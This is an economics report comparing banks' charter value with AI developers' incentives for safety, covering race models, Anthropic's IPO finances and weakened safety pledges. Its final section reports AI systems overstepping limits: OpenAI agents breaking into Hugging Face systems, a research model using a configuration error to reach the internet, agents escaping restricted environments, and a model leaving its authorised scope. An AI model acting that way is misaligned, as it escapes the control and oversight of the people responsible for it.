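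| Supervision of management | Managers give more weight to the bank's future, or can't make certain loans | Banks and supervisors | Examiners are too few or see the risk too late |

Entry limits have one advantage over capital rules and deposit insurance premiums, in that the regulator doesn't have to measure the bank's financial condition. The owners of a savings-and-loan in 1982 had some idea what their charter was worth, even though the firm's accounts overstated its capital. But a regulator can't set the value of a charter the way it can set a capital requirement, because that value also depends on interest rates, costs and competition from firms that need no charter.

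### Corbae and Levine's policy experiments

Corbae and Levine compare several of these tools in one model. Banks choose how many insured deposits to take and how risky to make their loans. Riskier loans return more if they succeed but succeed less often. New banks open as long as the profits they expect cover the cost of opening, so the number of banks depends on the rules. Managers make the decisions, and they value a dollar next year at 60 cents, while shareholders value it at 96.

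Fitting the model to US data from the late 1980s and early 1990s gave a market of three equal banks, each allowed up to $18.20 of debt per dollar of capital. The table compares this benchmark with four changes. The last two rows show results after the number of banks has adjusted, which takes twenty years on average in the model.

| Policy | Banks | Change in risk taken | Chance of failure in a year | Change in lending | Interest margin |
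|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 3 | | 37% | | 4.0% |
| Higher cost of entry | 2 | −15.2% | 27% | −17.5% | 5.0% |
| Lower cost of entry | 5 | +3.5% | 40% | +3.9% | 3.8% |
| Tighter limit on debt | 6.6 | −28.2% | 19% | −34.0% | 5.9% |
| More patient managers | 3.1 | −1.8% | 36% | 0% | 3.9% |

The failure rates are far too high for a real banking system, partly because all the banks in the model succeed or fail together. The table is more useful for comparing the tools than for predicting their actual effects.

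In the table, competition makes banks riskier and narrows the interest margin, which Corbae and Levine use to measure efficiency. If the cost of entry were the only tool, a policymaker who cared equally about risk and output would choose the market with two banks. A monopolist would cut both risk and lending too much. It takes 36 percent less risk than the benchmark banks and lends 45 percent less, while a planner who wanted the most output net of costs would cut risk by only 5 percent and lending by 23 percent.

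The case for entry limits weakens once the limit on debt is tight enough to constrain banks. In the model, new banks open until a bank is worth exactly what its owners paid to start it, and the debt limit ties its deposits to that sum. The value at stake per dollar of deposits is then the same however many banks there are. The chance of failure is 40 percent with either four or five banks, so at that point keeping out the fifth would not improve safety.

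Corbae and Levine conclude that tighter debt limits and better governance can provide the efficiency of competition without the fragility, with a negligible effect on lending. Their results support this for governance but not for debt limits. Their experiment cuts the limit from $18.20 of debt per dollar of capital to $4.50, raising capital from about $5.50 to $22 per $100 of deposits. Lending falls by 40 percent at first and is still 34 percent lower after new banks have opened. The interest margin ends up wider than in the market with two banks. For each percentage point drop in the chance of failure, the debt limit reduces lending by 1.9 percent and the higher cost of entry reduces it by 1.7 percent.

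The model probably overstates the harm from capital rules. Its banks can't sell new shares, so they can meet a tighter limit only by shrinking, whereas real banks could also issue shares or keep more of their profits. The planner would also have cut some of the lost lending. The two policies also differ in who gains. Reducing the market to two banks raises the value of each from $429 million to $1,034 million, whereas under the debt limit new banks compete that gain away.

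The governance experiment raises the value that managers place on next year's dollar from 60 to 65 cents. This makes banks slightly safer and margins slightly narrower, and does not reduce lending in the long run. The effect is small because the change is small, and it is not obvious how a regulator could bring about a much larger one. Corbae and Levine suggest changes to executives' pay and shareholdings, and boards that represent long-term shareholders. In the experiment, the tighter debt limit cuts risk by 29.8 percent with the more patient managers, compared with 29.7 percent without them.

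A 2022 review by Hirtle and Kovner found that closer bank supervision generally reduces risk without hurting profits, though studies disagree about whether it reduces lending.

Corbae and Levine also tested the model on US bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995, using Jiang and colleagues' measure of exposure to out-of-state competitors. A company that moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure had a charter value about 40 percent lower and share prices about 72 percent more volatile. They report both effects as about 50 percent, but those figures are differences in logarithms. They used the same method and period as Jiang and colleagues, so their results are not independent confirmation.

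The evidence on the other two tools is weaker still. Companies with more debt had more volatile shares, and those with more institutional shareholders had steadier ones, but Corbae and Levine don't claim that either relationship is causal. More debt makes a bank's shares more volatile even if its loans stay the same. A 1 percent loss on assets costs the owners a fifth of their money if capital is 5 percent of assets, and a tenth if it is 10 percent. Institutions may also prefer to buy steadier shares.

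### Capital rules that keep newcomers out

Capital rules can also limit entry. Marques (2025), in *Balancing Prudential Regulation and Competition Considerations in Banking*, a background paper for the OECD's competition committee, calls initial capital requirements a "price tag to entry". Under the international minimum, a bank must hold capital equal to 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, so the amount required grows with the bank. A fixed minimum sum or a complicated rulebook burdens small banks most, much as the 6,000-person rule did in the nineteenth century. Many countries therefore apply the full international rules only to banks above a certain size, often €20 billion to €30 billion in assets for those that operate mainly at home.

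Marques argues that competition and stability can support each other if regulators supervise banks well. Much of her evidence comes from comparisons between countries, which have known weaknesses, and her paper comes from the OECD's competition staff. Her account of the regulator's dilemma is more useful. A firm that behaves like a bank may never open if it must meet all the rules for banks, but if it stays outside them, it can grow unsupervised until it is large enough to endanger the system. Regulators would still face this dilemma under an entry limit, because the firms it keeps out may offer similar services without a charter.

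### Who has applied for a charter in 2025 and 2026?

American regulators are trying to increase entry. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) approved 1,025 new national banks from 1990 to 2008 and only 25 from 2011 to 2024, according to the yearly figures in the OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026). It received 18 applications in 2025 and approved seven. From January to 5 August 2026, it received 22 and approved 14.

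In August 2026 the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, said in the OCC newsroom (2026) that newcomers "drive innovation and expand consumer choice", and blamed the long decline in their numbers on regulators who had signalled that applicants "need not apply". The same month, in its *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026), the FDIC promised qualified applicants a provisional decision within 120 days, citing the vitality of the industry and local communities' need for credit and deposits. Delay had been a larger obstacle than refusal. In the year to April 2026, according to its *Transparency & Accountability* page, the FDIC approved 14 applications for deposit insurance and denied none, while two were withdrawn. The median wait was 195 days.

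Low interest rates may also explain why few people wanted to open a bank in the 2010s, since banks earned little on deposits. But applications stayed rare after rates rose, with five in 2023 and one in 2024, then jumped when the regulators changed their approach. That supports Gould's explanation, although demand from digital-asset companies also rose. Over half of the 40 applications involve digital assets, according to the OCC's *Comptroller Gould Discusses Digital Asset Innovation, GENIUS Next Steps* (2026).

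Many of the applicants will not compete with ordinary banks. National trust banks, which account for much of the increase, manage assets for clients but can't take deposits or make traditional loans (Banking Dive, 2025). Only three traditional community banks opened in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), which reports that organisers often cite high capital requirements as a main deterrent. At the 2026 rate, new community banks would add about 0.2 percent a year to the 4,336 insured institutions counted by the FDIC (2026). From 1936 to 1962, under the old test of need, all new banks added 0.7 percent a year. The new policy is therefore unlikely to reduce the value of existing charters much for some time.

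Even so, Banking Dive reports that existing banks' trade groups have pushed back against the rise in applications. They may have sound reasons, such as doubts about how safe the applicants are, but existing banks would also gain from keeping competitors out. In Corbae and Levine's model, each of two remaining banks gains about $600 million from the absence of a third, so its owners would be willing to spend that much to keep the market closed. Banks lobby against capital rules too, but regulators who defend those rules are resisting the industry, whereas existing banks want entry limits to stay. Many of the people harmed by those limits would have been customers of banks that never opened.

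### Will the regulator take the charter away?

The threat of closure can deter owners only before they decide whether to gamble. If they gamble and the loans fail, closing the bank can start runs on other banks, cut off credit to its borrowers and impose losses on the banks that lent to it. The regulator gains little from closing it except a reputation for strictness, which may discourage the next gamble. Owners who foresee this will take the threat less seriously, as many savings-and-loan owners could in the 1980s.

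Limiting entry can make the threat of closure less believable. With fewer banks, each is larger, and perhaps only a direct rival can afford to take over a failed one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a charter in an open market is worth $20 and the regulator closes a failed bank 60 percent of the time. The owners then expect to lose $12 of charter value if the bank fails, and with $5 of capital also at stake they stay careful. If protection raises the charter's value to $30 but the regulator would close such a large bank only 30 percent of the time, the expected loss of charter value falls to $9 and the owners gamble.

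Marques describes two cases in which a government put the rescue of a large bank ahead of competition. In 2008 the British bank Lloyds agreed to buy its failing rival HBOS. The Office of Fair Trading recommended a full investigation because the merged bank would hold about 30 percent of the market for current accounts. The government added financial stability to the legal grounds for approving a merger and let the deal through. The state soon had to put capital into Lloyds as well. The economist John Vickers later argued that waiving merger law had been a mistake and might have made the system less stable.

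In March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, with up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans and a government guarantee of up to 100 billion more. The financial regulator approved the takeover under an emergency clause that bypassed the ordinary merger review. In 2024 the regulator found that the merger had not eliminated effective competition in any market. But Switzerland now has one very large bank instead of two, and closing it would be harder than closing either of the two would have been.

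Mergers don't reliably make weak banks sound. When large Japanese banks merged after the failures of the late 1990s, those that had been weak stayed weak, and some moved closer to insolvency. Marques cites research suggesting that banks have often merged to become too big to fail. Since 2014, European Union law has set out how to close or restructure a failing bank with less public money, but national authorities have handled several failures under their own insolvency rules instead.

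Corbae and Levine estimate how expecting a rescue affects risk. They assume an 80 percent chance of a bailout in which owners and managers keep 72 percent of the bank's value, so on average they lose only 42 percent of the charter's value when the bank fails. In the worked example, the charter would have to be worth about $26 rather than $11 to stop the owners gambling. In the model, banks respond by taking more risk and lending more. The guarantee also makes banking more profitable, so the number of banks eventually rises by almost half, which increases risk further.

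That last result would favour limiting entry if governments can't stop themselves from rescuing banks. But it depends on every bank, including the newest, having the same chance of rescue, and in practice the largest banks benefit most. As Marques points out, a guarantee that favours the largest banks discourages new ones from opening. It also protects the banks whose owners have the least reason to fear closure.

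## Would protected profits give AI developers the same reason to be careful?

Opening a bank in the United States requires a charter, but training an AI model does not. Even so, economists have begun to ask whether AI companies would take fewer risks if they had fewer rivals, much as Keeley asked about banks. They focus mainly on frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the most capable level available. A developer that spends three more months testing a model gives its rivals three months to release a better one.

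A developer with secure profits could withstand that delay, and it would have more to lose if an accident ruined it. But it could also spend the profits on lobbying and keep its position however careless it was.

### The case for fewer and richer developers

The argument that rivalry makes AI less safe goes back at least to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which a journal published in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can finish sooner by skimping on safety. Each team also has a degree of enmity, e, between 0 and 1, and values a rival's victory at 1 − e, according to *AI race*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins and has no reason to skimp on safety, while if e is 1, a rival's victory is worth nothing to it. *Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and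 more enmity can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe how such a race could unfold between companies. One company spends less on safety to move faster, and its rivals do the same to avoid falling behind. They all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. A company far ahead of the others has less reason to trade safety for speed, which supports the case for protecting a leader. But this argument assumes that the first company to enter a market has an advantage, and Askell and colleagues accept that later entrants often do better.

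Thin profits can also lead companies to cut corners on safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of early commercial airlines, which had high fixed costs and sometimes neglected safety procedures to keep fares competitive. It adds that there are no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

The closest equivalent to the charter value hypothesis for AI developers is a model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). It describes firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and devotes a larger share to speed when it has more rivals. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

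Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. With few firms, it may make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra money on safety. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Entry limits also supported banks, but by raising their future profits instead of giving them money to spend now.

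### Would an accident cost a developer its future profits?

A bank's owners can lose their charter if a gamble fails, but many AI accidents would barely affect the developer's finances. If someone uses a model to make intimate images of a person without their consent, the victim suffers most of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this example and adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly, appear late or are hard to trace.

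A damaged reputation could reduce a developer's future sales, and the 2025 edition suggests that this may be a stronger reason for safety than short-term competition implies. But reputation works as an incentive only if customers can tell which models are safe. Askell and colleagues doubt that they can, because even specialists find neural networks hard to interpret, and waiting for failures to reveal the unsafe models exposes everyone to harm.

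Where customers notice safety, competition may increase it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several that compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads the sellers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of the safety it provides. Frontier developers are often in the supplier's position, so having more to lose might not be enough to make them invest more.

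An accident could also do more damage than its developer can pay for. Askell and colleagues note that companies may then give the worst risks too little weight. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer worth $200 billion could cause an accident that does $2 trillion of damage, and that a court would make it pay everything it has. A precaution that makes the accident one percentage point less likely saves the public $20 billion on average but saves the owners only $2 billion, so they would not pay $3 billion for it. If protected profits made the company worth $400 billion, the precaution would save the owners $4 billion, and they would pay. In this case, protected profits give the owners more reason to be careful, much as they do for a bank's owners.

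A careful bank can gain when a rival fails, but a careful AI developer could lose all its profits if a rival's mistake caused a catastrophe that ended profits across the industry. Dziuda explains that firms may therefore join a race they expect to leave them worse off, since a catastrophe would harm them whether they took part or not. Early models often left out this shared risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, developers that follow safety procedures pay more and move more slowly, and only those that don't follow them bear the risk.

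### Could anyone take a licence away?

Bank regulators can compare a bank's assets with its debts, though they have often done so badly. Nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that people had an extremely limited ability to measure the expected harm of an AI system. Testing has improved since then, but a regulator would still have trouble proving, before an accident, that a developer had become unsafe. After a catastrophe, there might be no working regulator or court to punish the developer.

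In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks them to set up internal controls and outside audits. As Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out, the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop. (Li Gan is not the Gan who studied Texas savings-and-loans.)

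Even if Congress created a licence, officials might be reluctant to revoke it. If only three companies could train frontier models, closing one would disrupt its customers and leave the market to the other two. Closing a company also wouldn't remove its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. As with the largest banks, protection could make a company more valuable but also less likely to lose its licence.

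Regulators might find a penalty smaller than closure easier to use. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that would arrange for developers to share computing power and data, and charge a fee set to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from faster progress. A developer that tried to bypass the intermediary would risk losing access to future deals. This threat would work only if the deals were worth much more than the fee and the intermediary could detect cheating.

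### Profits already held and profits still to be won

In the first banking example, a more valuable charter raised the owners' possible loss from gambling but not their possible gain. An AI developer that rushes, however, improves its chance of winning the same profits it would lose in an accident. Doubling those profits doubles both the expected gain from rushing and the possible loss.

The following example is invented and doesn't come from any of the race models. A careful developer has a chance s of leading the market. Rushing raises this to s + d, but adds a probability q of an accident, in which the developer loses a share f of its winnings. It pays to rush if

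(1 − qf)(s + d) > s

The size of the prize appears on neither side. With s = 0.5 and q = 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Gain in the chance of leading (d) | Share of winnings lost in an accident (f) | Left side of the inequality | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5225 | rush |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.4845 | be careful |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5075 | rush |

If the developer would lose everything in an accident, it rushes when rushing raises its chance of leading by more than about 2.6 percentage points. If it would lose only a tenth of its winnings, a gain of about a quarter of a point is enough to make it rush.

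If care also costs money, a larger prize can encourage care, as the charter value hypothesis suggests, or discourage it. Suppose care costs $1 billion. In the second row, being careful raises expected winnings by 1.55 percent of the prize, so it pays for itself if the prize is worth more than about $65 billion. In the first row, being careful lowers expected winnings, so a larger prize makes rushing more attractive.

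Suppose the developer also has profits that it will keep whoever leads, unless an accident destroys them. With a prize of $100 billion and the figures in the first row, rushing adds $2.25 billion to its expected winnings but creates a 5 percent risk of losing its secure profits. It will be careful if those profits are worth more than $45 billion. This is the charter value argument, and it applies to AI only to the extent that developers have secure profits. If an accident would destroy only a tenth of the prize and the secure profits, the secure profits would have to be worth more than $945 billion to make the developer careful.

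Li Gan's model makes the same distinction in more detail. Three labs divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. They go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every science. Each lab has a secure value, B, and a chance of winning a prize, Π, that depends on arriving early. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything for all of them. A lab will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, roughly the total risk of catastrophe, by at least

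Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value, Π/(Π + NB). Doubling both the prize and the secure value leaves π unchanged, so labs are no more or less willing to accept delay. Making a larger share of the value secure lowers π, which makes them more willing. The table uses Li Gan's figures of 0.25 percent for r and 0.075 for κ.

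| Prize compared with each lab's secure value | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |
| 3 times as large | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 9 times as large | 12.0% | 95% | 81% |

These figures are not forecasts. Li Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, competition for the prize accounts for an average of 44 percent of the extra danger from racing, instead of 65 percent. The rest arises because each lab ignores the other labs' losses from a catastrophe, and secure profits don't change that. The model also fixes safety spending at 5 percent of computing power, so it can't show whether richer labs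 would spend more on safety.

Reducing the number of labs also slows the race. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Two labs are more careful mainly because each has fewer rivals to take the prize from. They don't have more to lose, since each lab's secure value stays the same in this comparison. If limiting entry also raised their secure profits, it would slow them further.

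Even a company with no rivals may take large risks. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a monopolist keeps developing AI as long as the proportional gain in profits exceeds the risk of disaster. If another year of development would raise its profits by 4 percent and carry a 3 percent chance of ending them, it goes ahead whether it earns $1 billion or $100 billion a year. In the model, two competing firms never stop earlier than the monopolist would.

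Competing firms may restrain themselves if the danger is great enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. The firms race if the hazard is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but slowing to the pace of safety research is. Staying at that pace is harder if the firms can hide what their latest models can do. By contrast, the older *Racing to the precipice* found that teams are more dangerous when they know more about each other. Each team in that model decides only once, so it can't respond when a rival slows down.

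People in a race seem to care about their position as well as their possible losses. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The results suggest that unsafe choices came from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not from attitudes to risk alone. The participants were not running companies, but the finding is a reason to doubt that giving developers more to lose would be enough to make them careful.

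### Are developers' profits secure now?

Most of the profits from AI models still seem to be open to competition. Goldstein and Salib (2026), writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, argue that training the world's best model is very expensive but matching it six months later is cheap, and they cite the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, which matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also argue that user data no longer matters much for improving models, so having many customers gives a company less of an advantage. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* says that little ties customers to one model, and that the extra profits from scarce computing power go to Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the makers of memory chips.

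If this is right, keeping out new developers would not make the existing ones secure, because they could still take each other's customers, as banks can by raising their deposit rates. An American licence also would not stop a foreign company from offering a cheap copy six months later.

Li Gan finds that the opposite policy, having every lab publish its research findings immediately, could work better. No lab could then get ahead, and each would have the same chance of winning the prize whatever its speed. In the model, labs slow to the pace that is best for all of them together, even if their profits are small, because going faster no longer gives them an advantage. But labs could keep some findings private or publish them late, and foreign rivals could use the published ones. Existing open-weight models don't amount to full publication, since a company can release a model without publishing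 all the research behind it.

### Protection for careless companies

Entry limits protect careless companies as well as careful ones, and a careless AI developer could stay profitable for years without causing an accident that people could trace to it. New companies that might have been more careful would be unable to compete with it.

Askell and colleagues think that a company certain to keep its monopoly would still have some market incentives to make its products safe, but weaker ones. Corrigan (2025) argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, that an open market drives established companies to keep improving and lets start-ups bring in new products. This argument against entry limits is weaker if faster improvement is dangerous, as in the race models, and stronger if companies compete to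 be safer, as in Tsoy's model.

The effect of a new competitor also depends on who it is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public AI project can improve the outcome in some conditions, partly because private firms become more cautious in response. A general limit on entry could keep out such a project.

Protected companies could also use their profits to avoid the consequences of an accident. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that large technology companies protect their position by locking in customers, bending the law and influencing politics, and can gamble on AI because "the house always wins". The institute campaigns against these companies' power, and it is uncertain whether they could avoid the cost of a serious accident. But if they could, they would have less reason to be careful. In the earlier example, with a prize of $100 billion and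 secure profits of $60 billion, the developer in the first row of the table would be careful, since rushing would gain it $2.25 billion and cost it $3 billion on average. If lobbying halved the share it would lose in an accident, rushing would gain it about $3.6 billion and cost it $1.5 billion, so it would rush.

Developers' support for regulation is hard to interpret for the same reason. Fudenberg and Koh note that some critics expect government intervention mainly to protect established firms and their profits. Bueno de Mesquita replies that firms may sincerely want rules that bind everyone, because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. The kind of rule a company asks for is better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation. A limit on how fast every developer may advance would restrict the company too, while an expensive licence would mostly restrict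 its future competitors.

In Li Gan's model, limiting speed also lowers the risk more than limiting the number of labs does. If one rule set the pace for all three labs, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent, but the takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most a year, the chance would be 47 percent, slightly below the 53 percent for two labs with no rule. The rule would have to bind every lab, because if one slowed down alone, the others would slow only a little and the chance would fall to 57 percent. Labs that agreed on a pace among themselves might also face questions under competition law, as banks would if they agreed on prices.

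## How have leading AI developers behaved as their revenue and lead grew?

The race models predict that developers with secure profits will be more cautious. Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how secure those profits were, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies and Google's AI models were a small part of its business. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Its accounts, together with leaks about OpenAI's, allow a rough comparison of what these companies had to lose with how they behaved.

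The comparison can't establish cause because there are only a few frontier developers, and during 2026 their revenue, their rivals, the abilities of their models and the political pressure on them all changed within months. If a company became richer and also relaxed its safety rules, either change could have happened without the other.

### Do these companies earn rents?

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). It reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). Its operating loss shrank from $8.06 billion in 2025 to about $1.3 billion in those nine months. Its net loss was much larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to The Indian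 Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Investors held instruments that could convert into shares, and when the shares became more valuable, Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss.

OpenAI's finances look very different. The table compares the third quarter of 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
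| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion |

OpenAI's figures are unaudited and come from press reports. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) repeats The Information's lower estimate of its loss, while Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites the Financial Times for the higher one. Anthropic published its figures in a filing it is legally responsible for, though quarterly results are not normally audited either. The two companies' revenues are also not quite comparable. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

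OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to unnamed sources cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was almost 20 percent below its own projections.

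A company can have market power and still run an operating loss. AI developers may be spending their extra profit on computing power to win each other's customers, as banks spent theirs on branches under deposit-rate ceilings. Computing power cost Anthropic 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that its spending on computing is growing fourfold each year. But profits aren't secure if a company has to spend them to keep up with its competitors, and it can't lose them in an accident if it has already spent them.

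Free competitors also limit how long a developer can profit from a lead. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. A developer that charges a high price for its newest model therefore has about four months before customers can get a similar one without paying for a licence. OpenAI has also been competing on price. In October it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two other models in its range.

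So far, customers have not left Anthropic in large numbers. By September 2026, those who had been buying from it a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, including those who had cut back or stopped. This could mean that businesses find it hard to switch, or only that demand for AI is growing so fast that every good supplier gains. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and a bank that relied this heavily on five depositors would not regard them as a safe source of profit.

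### Is a market value of $1.75 trillion like a valuable charter?

An AI developer's nearest equivalent to charter value is what investors will pay for the company beyond the money it already has. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. They closed just over $97 on the first day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and received about $105 billion from the share sale and a private placement alongside it. Subtracting both from $1.75 trillion, and ignoring spending in between, leaves about $1.5 trillion that investors were paying for its future profits.

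Most of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation depends on the chance of much larger profits later. The company reported an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent for the third quarter, which leaves out some costs. If its sales and margin stayed at that quarter's level, it would earn about $10 billion a year. An investor who wanted a 10 percent return would pay about $100 billion for those earnings, less than 7 percent of the valuation.

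This matters because, in the earlier race example, only secure profits gave a developer more reason to be careful, while the size of the prize made no difference. Anthropic's market value is therefore a poor measure of its incentive to be careful, much as Tobin's q was a poor measure for banks whose value came from deposit insurance. The value is also unstable. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that before the sale, some investors lowered their estimate of it from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances.

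Anthropic's obligations also make it expensive to slow down. It has agreed to pay cloud companies about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of these contracts. Other counts, some of which include conditional agreements, run to $807 billion or nearly $900 billion. Equal yearly payments on the $450 billion would be between $45 billion and $64 billion, compared with annual sales of $68 billion at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic would still owe the money if it stopped training for six months. It could use some of the idle computing power to serve customers, but a fixed bill of this size gives managers a reason to keep revenue growing, much as debt puts pressure on a bank with little capital.

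### Who would bear the loss?

The charter value hypothesis assumes that the people who choose the risks share the owners' losses. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), Anthropic's seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the sale price. They have far more to lose than a hired bank manager with few shares. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they will also hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes. They will therefore control the company while bearing about a tenth of any fall in its value.

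A separate trust can appoint and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, so a high share price gives them no reason to be careful. Anthropic relies instead on their expertise and their commitment to its public purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the prospectus closely, says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

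Rivals also own part of Anthropic. Google and Microsoft both invested in the private placement, and Google sells Anthropic much of its computing power. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer risks when they mind a rival's victory less. Owning shares in a rival should make a company mind that rival's victory less, although a small stake would hardly outweigh the value of winning.

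### A promise that depends on being ahead

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change came while the company's revenue was growing rapidly. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so the company should have become more careful if caution depended on revenue. The race models explain the new policy better because they tie caution to the size of a company's lead. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting". If the race models are right, entry limits would help only if they lengthened the front-runner's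 lead, and keeping new companies out would not do that while three or four strong ones remained.

Other developers had also weakened their commitments, according to a July 2026 report by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules. The institute gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

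The three companies with the best grades were all large and had a great deal to lose, and two of the three that failed were smaller, which matches the pattern Keeley found among banks. But xAI failed even though its owner, SpaceX, had raised at least $75 billion in a share sale the month before, and the leading companies weakened their promises as they grew. The comparison may also be weak evidence about risk, because a large company can afford staff to write and publish safety policies, and published policies are easier to grade than what happens inside a company.

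### What made them stop?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI said the pause was for two weeks.

In a second incident in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it tasked teams of AI agents with breaking out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the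 flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

Late in September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the strongest evidence of restraint in the record, because OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold while it was losing about a dollar on every dollar of sales. It still released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra that month.

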